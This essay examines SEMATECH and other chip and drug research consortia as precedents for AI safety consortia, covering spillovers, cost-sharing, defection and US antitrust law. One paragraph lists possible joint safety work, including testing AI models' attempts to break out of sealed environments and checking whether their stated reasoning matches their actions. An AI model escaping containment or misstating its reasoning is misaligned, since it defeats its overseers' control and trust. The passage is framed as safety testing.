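# SEMATECH and other government–industry research consortia as precedents for AI safety consortia

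## What a pre-competitive research consortium is

SEMATECH, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology", was a research consortium that 14 American chip makers formed in 1987 and 1988 with US government help. Its members included direct competitors such as Intel, Texas Instruments and AMD. American producers had been losing ground to Japanese ones, mainly in manufacturing, and the members agreed to work together on the machines and methods for making chips while each continued to design and sell its own. The Defense Department paid half of the $200 million annual budget (Flamm and Wang, *SEMATECH Revisited*, 2003). Federal funding ended by mutual agreement in fiscal 1996, and the members then funded the consortium themselves.

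A research consortium is an organisation through which several independent firms fund, and often carry out, research together. Governments have helped pay for such consortia since the 1970s, in fields including chips, cars and medicines. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face proposals to do something similar for safety. They compete for the same customers and often for the same staff, much as the chip makers did. To judge whether they can do safety research together, as rival chip makers did manufacturing research, we first need to understand what made the chip makers willing to share anything.

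### What makes research pre-competitive

Pre-competitive research produces results that rivals are willing to share because they compete on what each builds with them. *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech* (Webre, 1987), an assessment for the US Congress, describes how the chip makers planned to separate shared work from competitive work. The consortium would build a pilot production line and prove new techniques on it, while the individual companies would do all the full-scale manufacturing. Every member would learn how to make a better chip and would decide for itself which chips to make.

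The term "pre-competitive" suggests an early stage of research, before anyone has a product in mind, and some official uses do define it by stage. The subsidy rules from the Uruguay Round of world trade talks, quoted in IP-Watch's *US Industrial Policies, R&D, and the WTO's Definition of Non-Actionable Subsidies* (2010), shielded government aid from retaliation up to 75 per cent of the cost of "industrial research" but only 50 per cent of the cost of "pre-competitive development activity". Here the term refers to the later of the two stages, which is nearly the reverse of what most people in industry mean by it.

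Firms tend to use "pre-competitive" for whatever they have decided not to compete over. In *Pre-Competition*, the law professors Contreras and Vertinsky (2016) collected definitions from drug companies and the agencies that deal with them, and found no single accepted one. Some definitions depended on the kind of data, some on the rules for publishing results, and some on who took part. Contreras and Vertinsky describe a shift towards treating the boundary as "an industry choice rather than an objective standard". One Pfizer executive expected that areas his company then treated as competitive could later become pre-competitive.

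The term "pre-competitive" describes firms' incentives more than the science. The same result can be pre-competitive in one industry and a trade secret in another. Contreras and Vertinsky give the example of laboratory tools, many of which drug companies regard as common inputs, while the companies that make the tools compete hard over them. Similarly, chipmakers that all buy their etching machines treat a better etching process as shared know-how, while the company that builds the machines depends on it for its business.

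Two drug-industry consortia show that the stage of research does little to determine whether it counts as pre-competitive. In 1999, ten drug companies, two technology firms and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, set up the SNP Consortium, which did early-stage research, mapping single-letter differences in human DNA. It published everything, gave its members no early access, and left them free to patent whatever they discovered with the map. The International Serious Adverse Events Consortium works at a much later stage, looking for genetic markers of dangerous reactions to medicines already approved and on sale, yet rival companies still share the results.

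Sharing research stops being attractive, though, when it destroys the reason to pay for the next step. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Toward Developing a Cultural, Legal, and Behavioral Framework for Precompetitive Collaboration* (2011), several speakers at a workshop wanted to extend shared research as far as the first proof in patients that a drug works. Stephen Eck of the drug company Eli Lilly pointed out that if the shared trial succeeded, the drug would become generic at once, and nobody would pay for the large final trials. For AI, this means that whether a piece of safety research is pre-competitive depends partly on what each developer hopes to sell.

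### Why rivals pool research, and why they hold back

The economic case for a consortium begins with spillovers, the benefits of one firm's research that reach other firms without payment. A chip maker that finds a cleaner way to process wafers may soon see competitors using it. Webre cites a study of who profited from new chips. Innovators lost their lead in market share in about two-thirds of cases when the device improved step by step on its predecessor, but kept it in about three-quarters of cases when the device was radically new. As these results would suggest, American firms had put most of their research money into new designs and, by industry estimates, no more than 10 to 15 per cent into manufacturing.

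Free-riding means benefiting from research that others fund while paying less than one's share. A chip maker could have stayed out of SEMATECH and waited for equipment suppliers to build the results into machines that anyone could buy.

Economists give the spillover a number, β, between 0 and 1. In the models that Flamm and Wang review, a firm's "effective" research is its own spending plus β times its rival's:

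effective research of firm 1 = H₁ + β × H₂

where H₁ and H₂ are what the two firms spend. If each spends $10 million and β is 0.5, each has the benefit of $15 million. If they pool everything in a joint laboratory and share all results, β rises to 1 and each has the benefit of $20 million.

In the models, however, pooling leads to more effective research only if the members make a binding commitment to a level of spending. When each member decides for itself how much to pay into the joint laboratory, a firm that cuts its payment by $1 million loses $1 million of research, but so does its rival, so the firm does not fall behind. It also gains no edge by paying more. Every member therefore pays too little, and the models predict less effective research than under any other arrangement, including not pooling. If the members instead commit together to a level of spending, the joint laboratory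 produces more effective research than any other arrangement in the models.

Flamm and Wang are cautious about applying this theory to the real SEMATECH. Its members funded common projects but kept competing in their own laboratories, where they guarded their results. Only part of the industry belonged, and the models leave out the government subsidy. Still, the theory explains why so much of the history of consortia concerns dues and notice periods.

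Cost-sharing is the rule that sets how much of a consortium's budget the government pays and how much each member pays. SEMATECH's founders tied each company's dues to its chip revenue. Matching funds are public money that a government pays in fixed proportion to what the members pay. The government matched SEMATECH's dues one to one, so each dollar of dues bought two dollars of research. Matching makes it less tempting for members to hold back their own money.

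The public benefit from such money depends on additionality, meaning the research that happens only because the consortium or its subsidy exists. Webre estimated that American chip makers spent $200–300 million a year on manufacturing research and their equipment suppliers another $500 million, and that SEMATECH's planned $250 million would raise the total by about a third. That estimate assumes members don't cut their own research. A company that pays $10 million in dues and cuts $10 million from its own research adds nothing to the total. It may save money by no longer duplicating its rivals' work, which is useful but a weaker reason for a subsidy.

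Members can also defect, either by leaving a consortium or by staying in it while withholding money, staff or knowledge. Departures are easy to see, as when three companies left SEMATECH in 1992, but withholding is harder to detect. Much of a consortium's knowledge passes through assignees, employees whom member firms lend to it for a fixed time, and their employers decide whom to send and what they may say. The Institute of Medicine's *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration* (2011) records a recollection by William Spencer, SEMATECH's chairman emeritus, of an engineer whose company had told her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet". A company that gives such instructions can pay its dues in full and contribute very little. By Spencer's account, the wariness faded as the engineers found that their companies had been working separately on the same problems.

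How much members fear one another depends partly on whether their cooperation is horizontal or vertical. Horizontal cooperation is joint work among firms that sell competing products, such as two carmakers developing an engine together. Vertical cooperation is joint work between firms and their suppliers or customers, such as a group of chip makers paying an equipment company to improve a machine they all buy. Each chip maker can then get the better machine without opening its factory to a competitor. SEMATECH put growing emphasis on work with suppliers even in its early years.

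### Consortia and other joint bodies

Proposals for AI safety often involve one organisation pooling research, writing standards, policing its members and awarding grants. Different kinds of organisation usually do these jobs, and they need different things from their members.

| Body | What participants do together | What comes out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research consortium | Pay for shared research and often carry it out | Results that members can use | SEMATECH |
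| Standards body | Agree on common specifications and test methods | Written standards, usually voluntary | International Organization for Standardization |
| Self-regulatory body | Write rules of conduct and enforce them on one another | Rules, inspections, penalties | Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, for American stockbrokers |
| Trade association | Represent the industry and exchange information | Lobbying, meetings, guidance | Semiconductor Industry Association |
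| Government grant programme | Apply separately for public money | Research by the winning applicants | US National Science Foundation grants |

The quickest way to tell a research consortium from a looser collaboration is usually to check whether it funds shared projects. *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium* (Poster, Postek and colleagues, 2022) describes a working group on disinfection by ultraviolet light with more than 100 members from companies and public bodies. The group coordinates, shares information and has drawn up a plan for future standards. Poster and colleagues nonetheless decline to call it a consortium, because it does not fund shared projects. Many bodies with "consortium" or "partnership" in their names would not meet this criterion either.

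In practice the types overlap. Poster and colleagues also describe a US government programme, now closed, that awarded competitive grants to start or strengthen industry consortia. They describe a long-running scheme of university research centres too, in which companies' membership fees pay for the research and the National Science Foundation pays for operations. A consortium can develop a test method and pass it to a standards body. The Frontier Model Forum, which several frontier developers founded in 2023, already does more than one of the jobs in the table. The distinction matters mostly for what we can infer from history. SEMATECH's record is good evidence about rivals pooling research on a common problem, but poor evidence about whether rivals will inspect and punish one another, because its members never undertook to do that.

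### What joint AI safety research could include

Four kinds of work come up most often. Developers could jointly build tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, along with methods for drawing out abilities that a model does not show at first. They could develop methods for inspecting models, including ways to trace a model's behaviour to the calculations inside it and to check whether its stated reasoning matches what it does. They could design sealed test environments, in which a model can act on realistic tasks without reaching the outside world, and share the results of attempts to break out of them. They could also pool records of accidents, near misses and misuse in a common format, so that one developer can learn from another's failure. These projects differ in what they produce (a set of test questions, a piece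 of software, a laboratory, a database) and in what a developer would have to reveal in order to contribute.

### Why competition law is wary of rivals who cooperate

Customers benefit when sellers compete, so competition law (called antitrust law in the United States) forbids many agreements between sellers to stop competing. A common concern is that competitors who meet to discuss research will end up discussing prices. A glossary in the Institute of Medicine's *Extending the Spectrum of Precompetitive Collaboration in Oncology Research* (2010) defines pre-competitive collaboration as competitors working towards goals that a group can reach more effectively and that could benefit everyone. This definition would also cover price-fixing if "everyone" meant only the participants.

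Joint research carries its own risks. Webre worried that SEMATECH's members might use it to redefine the standards for electronic products in a way that shut out non-members, though he thought it was unlikely to become a barrier to competition because its results would probably spread. He also noted that a single industry-wide agenda may be less varied than the separate programmes it replaces. This is a real drawback for safety work, because if every developer relies on the same test, they will all overlook the problems it fails to detect.

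A less obvious danger is that rivals agree to do less research. In the same models that support pooling, this happens when spillovers are small, because a firm's research then mostly helps it take sales from its competitors. Firms that set their research budgets together take those lost sales into account and spend less. This leaves the firms better off but makes buyers wait longer for better products. American regulators therefore look for harm to competition in research itself, even before any product exists.

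The label "pre-competitive" gives no legal protection. Contreras and Vertinsky could find no American antitrust statute, regulation, agency guideline or court decision that recognised the term or tried to define it. The closest protection is a 1984 law that spares partners who register a joint project from triple damages, though they can still be sued. The SNP Consortium called its science pre-competitive, but it also registered under that law and barred its members from exchanging competitive information in connection with its work.

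## Japan's chip project and the first American consortia, 1976–1987

Congress had the success of a Japanese research association in mind when it passed the 1984 law that spares registered joint projects from triple damages, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *SEMATECH semiconductor manufacturing equipment development*. The association ran the VLSI project, named for "very large scale integration", which means putting huge numbers of transistors on a single chip. Europeans and Americans began copying the project before anyone understood well why it had worked.

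### The VLSI project

In 1975 word spread in Japan that IBM's next computers would use a new generation of very dense chips. The following year the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) started a project to catch up with IBM, bringing together Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. Toshiba had already stopped making general-purpose computers, and the other four were the only Japanese firms that still did, according to Sigurdson's *VLSI Revisited* (2004). Consumer electronics companies such as Sharp and Matsushita did not take part.

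Accounts of the budget differ. Sigurdson puts the ministry's contribution at 30 billion yen over four years, matched by the companies. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project* gives a total of about 70 billion yen, including 29 billion in subsidies. On these figures, the public share was between two-fifths and a half.

The five companies and the Electro Technical Laboratory, a state research institute, sent researchers to a joint laboratory on NEC's premises. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation* describes this laboratory as the centre of the project. Sigurdson notes that it had its own entrance and dining room so that NEC would gain no advantage from its location. The shared research covered manufacturing methods, mainly lithography (the printing of circuit patterns onto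 silicon) and the quality of silicon crystals. The project did not cover chip architecture or devices. Some companies probably also cooperated in smaller groups, because METI, the ministry that succeeded MITI, counts seven member companies, including a joint venture between Fujitsu and Hitachi.

Equipment makers had a lesser role. The association paid Canon and Nikon for machines and services but, to prevent free-riding, did not share research results with them or include them in its discussions.

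By 1989 Japanese companies held 53 per cent of the world chip market, against 37 per cent for American ones, and many foreign observers gave the VLSI project much of the credit. Sigurdson describes a consensus that it raised the manufacturing standard of all five members. Flamm and Wang cite a revisionist assessment, Martin Fransman's *The Market and Beyond* (1992), which treats this favourable account as the conventional wisdom of foreigners. Some company insiders went further and told Sigurdson that the project had failed. They said that the firms had joined for the government money, that the researchers they sent had little backing from their business departments, and that only the equipment makers had gained. This last claim seems at odds with the exclusion of those makers from the results, and with an estimate that a quarter to a third of the budget was spent on machines from the United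 States.

The market figures cannot settle the argument because, as Sigurdson points out, the Japanese firms were also good at quality control and could pay for new factories with income from their other businesses. The figures also do not show how much manufacturing research the five firms would have done without a subsidy. The project's main technical bet, that chip makers would need electron beams to draw circuits by the 1980s, was wrong because optical methods kept improving. This mistake and American complaints about unfair trade ended hopes for a second stage.

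The American chip makers who founded SEMATECH concluded that rivals could share manufacturing research if the government paid about half the cost. Flamm and Wang trace SEMATECH's cooperative structure partly to Japan's VLSI project. But the founders departed from the Japanese model in their treatment of suppliers, giving an association of equipment and materials makers a seat on the board.

### What later studies of Japanese consortia found

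In *Japanese Research Consortia*, Branstetter and Sakakibara (1998) used data on individual firms to study 145 government-sponsored consortia. Firms that joined more consortia spent more on research and got more out of what they spent. The result held up when Branstetter and Sakakibara controlled for the possibility that firms that are good at research join more consortia. In their 1997 working paper, they attribute part of the effect to greater spillovers among the members.

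The finding on spending bears directly on additionality, because it suggests that members did not simply use consortia to replace their own research.

In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, a follow-up circulated in 2000 and published in 2002, Branstetter and Sakakibara asked which consortia did best. They counted each firm's patents in a consortium's target technology before, during and after the firm took part. Results were better where members had more to learn from one another, and consortia were most effective when they did basic research. Results were worse where members competed in the same product markets, though the evidence for this was weak.

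The VLSI project put direct competitors to work on manufacturing methods, so it was not the type of consortium that the study found more effective, and neither was SEMATECH. But patents are an imperfect measure of such projects, because a firm may prefer to keep a manufacturing improvement secret. The study is better evidence about which consortia produce patentable inventions than about which ones improve manufacturing.

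In 1997, Sakakibara surveyed firms about why they joined research consortia. She also argued that Japanese companies particularly needed one another because their links with universities were weak. In the United States, strong universities could meet some of that need.

### The Semiconductor Research Corporation

American chip makers began by funding university research together. In 1982 they set up the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), which pools companies' money for this purpose. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, list the SRC among the industry's first cooperative efforts and describe it as a main channel for industry's support of academic research.

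Professors and students did the SRC's research, so no company had to send its engineers to work beside a competitor's or describe the problems in its own factory. This also limited what the SRC could do about the industry's weakness in manufacturing, because much of the relevant knowledge was inside the factories. SEMATECH's founders kept the SRC and included it in their plans. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) reported that SEMATECH would fund about $10 million of research at universities and federal laboratories through the SRC.

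### MCC, a consortium without a large federal subsidy

The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) also dates from 1982. The IC2 Institute's *R&D Collaboration on Trial* calls it the first for-profit research consortium in the United States. Ten computer and chip companies founded it, including AMD, Motorola and Digital Equipment. According to Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete*, William Norris of Control Data, MCC's main promoter, recruited them by warning of Japan's plan for a "fifth-generation" computer that would approximate human thought. Private industry paid for all of MCC's research in the early years. Public help came from Texas, where the state university promised land and a $22 million building in Austin for $1 a year in rent.

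Each member paid a one-off fee of $500,000 for shares in MCC, then paid extra to subscribe to the research projects it chose. Other companies could become associates for $25,000 a year. Associates received limited information about MCC's work and, until 1988, could not take part in its projects. The entry fee for full members later rose to $1 million, then fell to $250,000 as MCC looked for new money.

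Because MCC's members paid by project, they could avoid funding research they did not want and could cut their contributions without leaving. Bobby Inman, MCC's first chief executive, told the Los Angeles Times in 1986 that it had 21 shareholders, and the National Academies' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992) gives the same number. But Texas Monthly reports that annual revenue fell from a high of $70 million to about $40 million by the mid-1990s.

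The companies that founded MCC had planned to lend it their own researchers, who would return with the results after a few years. This plan failed early because the companies would not release their best people and Inman did not want the ones they could spare. He hired 90 per cent of the researchers from outside. Many were talented, but some came from universities and knew little about the industry, and the outside hires had no colleagues to return to at a member company.

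Much of MCC's research never reached anyone who could use it. MCC sent out reports that few people read. When a member did send someone to look at the work, it was often one of its own researchers, who saw MCC as a competitor for his budget. Members also hesitated to describe their problems in detail in case their rivals heard. One MCC group wrote most of its chip-design software in LISP, a programming language that no member adopted. A vice president of Honeywell complained that his company had spent more than $16 million in the early years and "didn't get anything for it". NCR regularly sent scientists to Austin to look for technology it could use, but few other members did.

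In January 1987 the Los Angeles Times reported that Lockheed, Unisys and Allied-Signal would leave MCC at the end of the year (*Lockheed said it is leaving a high-tech consortium*, 1987). By March MCC was looking for replacements, and its directors had agreed to consider government money (*MCC High-Tech Consortium Selects New Chief*, Los Angeles Times). By 1994 private support had fallen to less than half its peak of over $60 million a year, while government funding had risen from nothing to more than $10 million, according to Washington Technology's *He Built It, But They Didn't Come* (1994).

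Poor research choices and the decline of the mainframe computer, on which several founders depended, also hurt MCC, so its record does not prove that a consortium needs a federal subsidy. It does show that members may take little from research that none of their own people have worked on. SEMATECH, which also settled in Austin, relied much more on assignees. The National Academies report that in March 1991 member companies had lent it about two-thirds of its 335 professional and technical staff, and suggest that this may have been its most important way of passing on technology. SEMATECH's founders also set dues by revenue, so a member could not reduce its dues by dropping projects.

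### The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984

Texas Monthly writes that Congress had to rewrite the antitrust laws to make room for MCC, and the National Academies describe MCC as one of the first ventures formed under the new law. Both accounts can be roughly right because, although MCC was already two years old when the *National Cooperative Research Act of 1984* took effect, the act gave existing ventures 90 days to register.

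The Act defines a "joint research and development venture" as a group of activities that two or more parties undertake for any of these purposes:

- theoretical analysis, experiments or systematic study;
- developing or testing basic engineering techniques;
- turning findings into practical applications for experiment and demonstration, including the experimental production and testing of prototypes, equipment, materials and processes;
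- collecting, exchanging and analysing research information.

The partners may run shared facilities, keep the work confidential, and patent and license what they find.

The Act's definition excludes some conduct even within a joint project. It does not cover competitors exchanging information about costs, sales, profits, prices, marketing or distribution unless the research reasonably requires it. It also excludes agreements among competitors to restrict production or marketing, a limit that would matter to AI developers who wanted to agree to delay a product. Restrictions on a member's other research, or on the sale and licensing of inventions from outside the venture, are covered only if they are reasonably necessary to protect proprietary information. Excluded conduct is not automatically illegal, but it is subject to ordinary antitrust law without the Act's protections.

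The Act protects conduct inside the definition in two ways. The first is a guaranteed "rule of reason" test. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", meaning illegal regardless of their effects. Under the Act, a court must instead judge whether a joint research venture is reasonable, considering everything that affects competition, including competition in research. This protection applies whether or not the venture has registered.

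The limit on damages does depend on registration. Someone who wins an ordinary private antitrust suit can collect three times the loss. A claimant who sues a registered venture can recover only the actual loss, plus interest and legal costs. The limit covers only conduct within the scope of the venture's disclosure, and the government can still sue for an order stopping the conduct. A defendant can recover its own legal costs if the claim was frivolous or in bad faith.

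To register, the partners must notify the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing their agreement, but they do not need anyone's approval. They must name the parties, describe the venture's nature and objectives, and report any change of membership within 90 days of the change. The government then has 30 days to publish a general notice, and keeps the rest of the filing confidential. The limit on damages takes effect when the government publishes the notice, or at the end of the 30 days if it has not done so.

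Congress extended this treatment to joint production in 1993. In the *National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993*, it found that people "may have been mistakenly" deterred from useful cooperation by their reading of antitrust law, which suggests that Congress acted largely to reassure them. The amended law, now called the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, covers the making of products, processes and services as well as research. It does not cover agreements to divide up markets, restrict production outside the venture, or exchange information about such production unless the venture reasonably requires it. It also does not cover joint production in existing factories unless the partners are making a new product or using a new technology. For production, the limit on damages applies only if the main facilities are in the United States and the controlling parties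 are American or come from countries that give American firms equal antitrust treatment.

SEMATECH's founders had only the narrower 1984 version to work with. Their planned pilot line fitted it well, because it counted as experimental production.

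## How SEMATECH was set up and paid for, 1986–1988

American chip makers had already tried to respond jointly to Japanese competition in 1981 and 1982, when they designed Operation Leapfrog, which had some of the same goals as SEMATECH. Webre reports that it failed when chip sales boomed in 1983 and 1984. A severe slump in 1985 and 1986 gave the companies a reason to try again, but this time they needed terms that would keep the members together after business improved.

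### The crisis in memory chips

American companies lost the most ground in dynamic random access memory chips, or DRAMs, the most widely used type of chip. They made more than three-quarters of the DRAMs sold on the open market in the mid-1970s but less than a quarter by the mid-1980s.

Chip makers also used DRAMs to develop and test new manufacturing methods. A DRAM consists mainly of one memory cell repeated hundreds of thousands of times, so production faults are easy to see, and a company that makes millions of DRAMs gets plenty of practice fixing mistakes. Some in the industry therefore feared that losing DRAMs would mean losing other chips later. Webre was less worried, because American firms still made other memory chips that could serve the same purpose, and IBM and AT&T still made DRAMs for their own products.

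Estimates differ on whether the United States had lost its overall lead. Fitch, in *Sematech Expands its Role in Contamination Control*, gives Japanese companies 44 per cent of the world market in 1987 and American companies about 38 per cent. Webre included the chips that companies such as IBM made for their own use, and put American firms still ahead in 1986, by 55 per cent to 40.

The evidence on manufacturing was clearer. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, told a symposium that in the industry's comparisons, Japanese plants got 98 per cent of their silicon wafers through the production line, while American plants managed 80 to 90 per cent (National Research Council, *The U.S. Experience*, 2003). Japanese plants also produced two to three times as many wafers in a given time with the same equipment, so better machines alone would not have closed the gap. Webre notes that Japanese companies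 often set aside one shift in three to service and recalibrate their machines, while American companies reportedly ran theirs until they needed maintenance.

In December 1985 a senior Defense Department official asked the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, to study what the industry's decline meant for weapons. The board's task force compared 25 chip products and processes and found that Japanese companies led in 12 and American companies in five, with the two about level in eight. These figures appear in *Federal Research* (1989), the first of several reviews of SEMATECH by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending for Congress. The task force reported in February 1987 that American leadership in chip manufacturing was "rapidly eroding", and its main recommendation was a consortium of industry and government. Some of the task force's members came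 from chip companies and research bodies, so they had an interest in what it recommended.

The companies that supplied chip makers were in trouble too. According to GAO's *Federal Research* (1990), American suppliers' share of the materials market fell from 25 per cent in 1984 to 17 per cent in 1988, and by 1989 four of the top five equipment suppliers were Japanese. About 700 American companies made chip-making equipment, but most had annual sales below $20 million and only one or a few products. Few could afford to develop a new generation of machines and wait years for a return.

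### The case for and against a subsidy

Webre wrote his analysis for the Congressional Budget Office, which gives Congress estimates and arguments but makes no recommendations. He argued that lost sales to Japan did not by themselves justify public spending, since industries rise and fall. In his view, the chip makers had to show that their research benefited the country in ways no company could charge for.

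National security was the most prominent argument for SEMATECH, but Webre considered it one of the weaker ones. The armed forces depended heavily on electronics. Computers and software had made up about 2 per cent of the cost of an F-4 fighter in the 1960s, while electronic components made up 40 to 50 per cent of the cost of an F-18. But the military's demand for imported chips was only 0.1 per cent of world output. The Defense Department could have stockpiled chips or built its own plants, though at greater cost than SEMATECH. The better argument was that weapons makers relied on the knowledge of a healthy commercial industry, which a stockpile would not preserve. Webre expected SEMATECH to help with this only indirectly and over the long term.

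Webre put more weight on spillovers. Federal agencies already spent $400–500 million a year on chip research, but much of it went to military needs, such as chips that could survive a nuclear war, or to materials with no early commercial use. The chip companies worked on their current problems and their next factory. That left a gap in between, where spillovers discouraged companies from investing. Cheaper chips would also lower costs for everyone who used computers. Studies of industrial research had found that society's return averaged about twice the return to the company that paid for it. Webre warned, however, that this average was little help in judging whether a particular project deserved a subsidy.

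His main objection was that the benefits might not stay in the United States. American members could take what they learned to their factories abroad, and equipment makers would sell improved machines to Japanese customers. Stopping those exports would cut the equipment makers' income and leave them less to spend on research.

There were also objections to the timing, since the industry was already returning to profit and the federal budget was in deficit. Webre calculated that about two-thirds of the drop in American producers' output between 1984 and 1985 came from the fall in world demand, which would have hurt them even if their market share had held steady. He also doubted that SEMATECH could restore their market share of the 1970s. Another objection was that if Congress paid for SEMATECH, other struggling industries could ask for the same, including some whose problems better technology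 would not solve.

Still, Webre preferred a research subsidy to protection from imports, because it dealt with a cause of high costs. In 1986 the United States had tried to help its chip makers by persuading Japan to accept minimum prices for memory chips. DRAM prices in the United States quickly quadrupled, which hurt American makers of electronic equipment. Webre concluded that the chip industry might offer "as good a case as can be made" for federal support on these grounds.

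### From proposal to plant

Charles Sporck of National Semiconductor pressed other chip makers to act together. In September 1986 the Semiconductor Industry Association set up a task force to plan the consortium. The founders had Japan's VLSI project in mind as a model, and in August 1987 they incorporated SEMATECH as a non-profit company. That December, Congress authorised the Defense Department to take part.

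By 1988 SEMATECH had 14 members:

- AMD, Harris, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, Motorola, National Semiconductor and Texas Instruments;
- AT&T, Digital Equipment, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, NCR and Rockwell.

The companies in the second group made or bought chips largely for their own equipment, so their interests differed somewhat from those of companies whose main business was selling chips. Moore recalled that some members expected SEMATECH to provide the next generation of technology, while others expected joint research on manufacturing.

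The founders proposed a budget of about $250 million a year for six years but got about $200 million a year, planned for five. Congress appropriated $100 million for each of the fiscal years 1988 and 1989, and the members agreed to pay at least as much. The law capped funding from all levels of government at half the cost of SEMATECH's research. Before the government released each payment, SEMATECH's accountants had to certify how much the members had contributed. By July 1989 the members had paid about $143 million and the Defense Department about $142 million.

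The true split between government and industry may have been less even. GAO's *Federal Research* (1992) mentions an earlier finding that at least two members had claimed reimbursement for part of their SEMATECH contributions, presumably under government contracts. If the government paid those claims, it paid more than half the cost.

States competed to host the plant, and in January 1988 SEMATECH chose Austin. Through the state university, Texas provided land, a five-storey office building and a warehouse that it partly converted into a chip factory. The city supplied power and waived some fees. Because state help counted towards the limit on public money, the members planned to match the value of the university's contribution as well. SEMATECH moved in that April and opened the factory in November. Its staff grew from 40 to 400 during 1988.

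The work had three stages, each defined by the width of the finest lines on a chip. SEMATECH would first show it could make chips with lines 0.8 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) wide, the standard of the day. It would then match Japan at 0.5 microns and take the lead at 0.35.

### What each member paid

Each member paid 1 per cent of its semiconductor revenue, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of 15 per cent of the members' part of the budget. If R is a company's revenue and P is the total that the members have to raise, then:

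dues = 1 per cent of R, but at least $1 million and at most 15 per cent of P

The calculation used the previous year's sales, including chips that one division of a company supplied to another. A company that made electronic equipment could instead pay based on the value of the chips it bought. SEMATECH does not appear to have published the formula, which Flamm and Wang take from Browning and Shetler's history of the consortium. Webre, writing before the terms were final, gives the maximum as 15 per cent of total funding, which would have allowed much larger payments.

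With $100 million to raise from the members, three companies of different sizes would pay as follows:

| Semiconductor revenue | 1 per cent of revenue | Dues | Dues as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $0.4 million | $1 million (minimum) | 2.5 per cent |
| $800 million | $8 million | $8 million | 1 per cent |
| $3 billion | $30 million | $15 million (maximum) | 0.5 per cent |

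The minimum applied to companies with revenue below $100 million and the maximum to those above $1.5 billion. Small companies therefore paid a larger share of their revenue than big ones, which may have discouraged some of them from joining. Moore considered it one of SEMATECH's disappointments that essentially no new American companies joined after the founders, even though the number of chip makers grew quickly.

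The maximum was meant to stop any one company from dominating the consortium. At $15 million each, at least seven members were needed to raise $100 million. The maximum also limited the damage if a large member left. Losing a company that paid $15 million could cost the consortium up to $30 million, including matching federal money, which was a serious loss but only 15 per cent of a $200 million budget.

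### Leaving, and holding back

Every member signed an agreement to pay its full dues for the first four years and to give two years' notice before leaving. A company paying $8 million a year would owe about $16 million more after deciding to leave. This was close to the binding commitment that makes pooled research work in the economists' models. The notice period also gave the other members time to find a replacement or cut the programme, which MCC's experience suggested they might need. Three members had withdrawn from MCC in 1986, mostly because of mergers and sales of businesses, and MCC had replaced only two.

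SEMATECH could use notice periods to secure a member's money, but not to make it send its best engineers. Members lent employees to SEMATECH, typically for two years, and the number a company could send depended broadly on its dues. In September 1989 there were 181 of these assignees, with between three and 27 from each company. To reassure members that they would get their people back, SEMATECH agreed not to hire an assignee permanently without the employer's consent. Robert Noyce, the first chief executive, also cajoled companies into sending good people, according to CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act*. One senior assignee told GAO that his company screened seven applicants for each one it put forward.

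Members could also limit what they shared. AT&T lent SEMATECH its process for making one kind of memory chip, which helped the new factory start quickly. But AT&T considered the process proprietary, so SEMATECH could not pass the detailed production data to the other members.

### Who could join

Full membership was open only to American-owned chip companies, including those with factories in Asia. NEC, which made chips at a plant in the United States, asked to join in 1988 and was rejected. The rule protected American companies better than it protected American production. Webre had pointed out that foreign companies' plants in the United States also provided jobs and trained engineers, and that members would be free in practice to use SEMATECH's results overseas.

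The minimum dues would have taken a tenth of the revenue of an equipment or materials supplier with annual sales of $10 million. American suppliers therefore formed their own organisation, SEMI/SEMATECH, which became a member. It passed information between the chip makers and their suppliers and helped to organise development projects. The suppliers gained collective representation and a route to SEMATECH's contracts, but they held one seat on the board, alongside the representatives of 14 customers.

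### Early access for members

To limit free-riding by chip makers that bought the improved machines without paying dues, the founders gave members first access to new technology. Others could license it for a royalty after a delay. For machines, the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow, quoted by Flamm and Wang, refer to "equipment holdback provisions" that gave members access before other buyers. Suppose an improved machine would save a chip maker $10 million a year. An outsider that could buy it at once would get the full saving without paying for the research. If it had to wait a year, it would lose $10 million in savings, more than the $8 million in dues that a company with revenue of $800 million would pay.

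Because of the head start, suppliers had to postpone some sales, and improvements spread more slowly to the rest of the American industry, even though that spread was one of the reasons for spending public money. Irwin and Klenow nonetheless argued that if SEMATECH's purpose was to fund research that others could easily copy, both the subsidy and the head start were essential to its existence. Without them, companies would be tempted to let their rivals pay for the research.

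It is less clear how strictly SEMATECH applied the rule. SEMATECH (1997) wrote in its final report to the Defense Department that non-members could buy the equipment "on an equal basis" with members. It had reason to stress how widely the benefits had spread, since it was accounting for $848 million of public money. The terms may also have loosened over time, as CSIS notes that SEMATECH significantly changed how it handled intellectual property.

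### What the government could and could not direct

A Commerce Department official gave GAO two reasons why the government's money for SEMATECH came from the Defense Department. The government could justify funding a private consortium only on national security grounds, and no other agency had enough money. The choice carried a risk, because SEMATECH needed cheap, reliable production and the department was used to buying performance at almost any price. Webre gives the example of a fast memory chip for missile defence that would cost $1,200 when a commercial version sold for $20 or less.

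Congress therefore limited the department's power to change the research programme. The members chose the projects and ran the consortium. Federal money came as grants, which did not tie SEMATECH to a fixed list of tasks as a procurement contract would have. In return, SEMATECH had to draw up a yearly operating plan in consultation with the department, work with universities and federal laboratories, and submit to outside audits. The department could use SEMATECH's technology on the same terms as a member.

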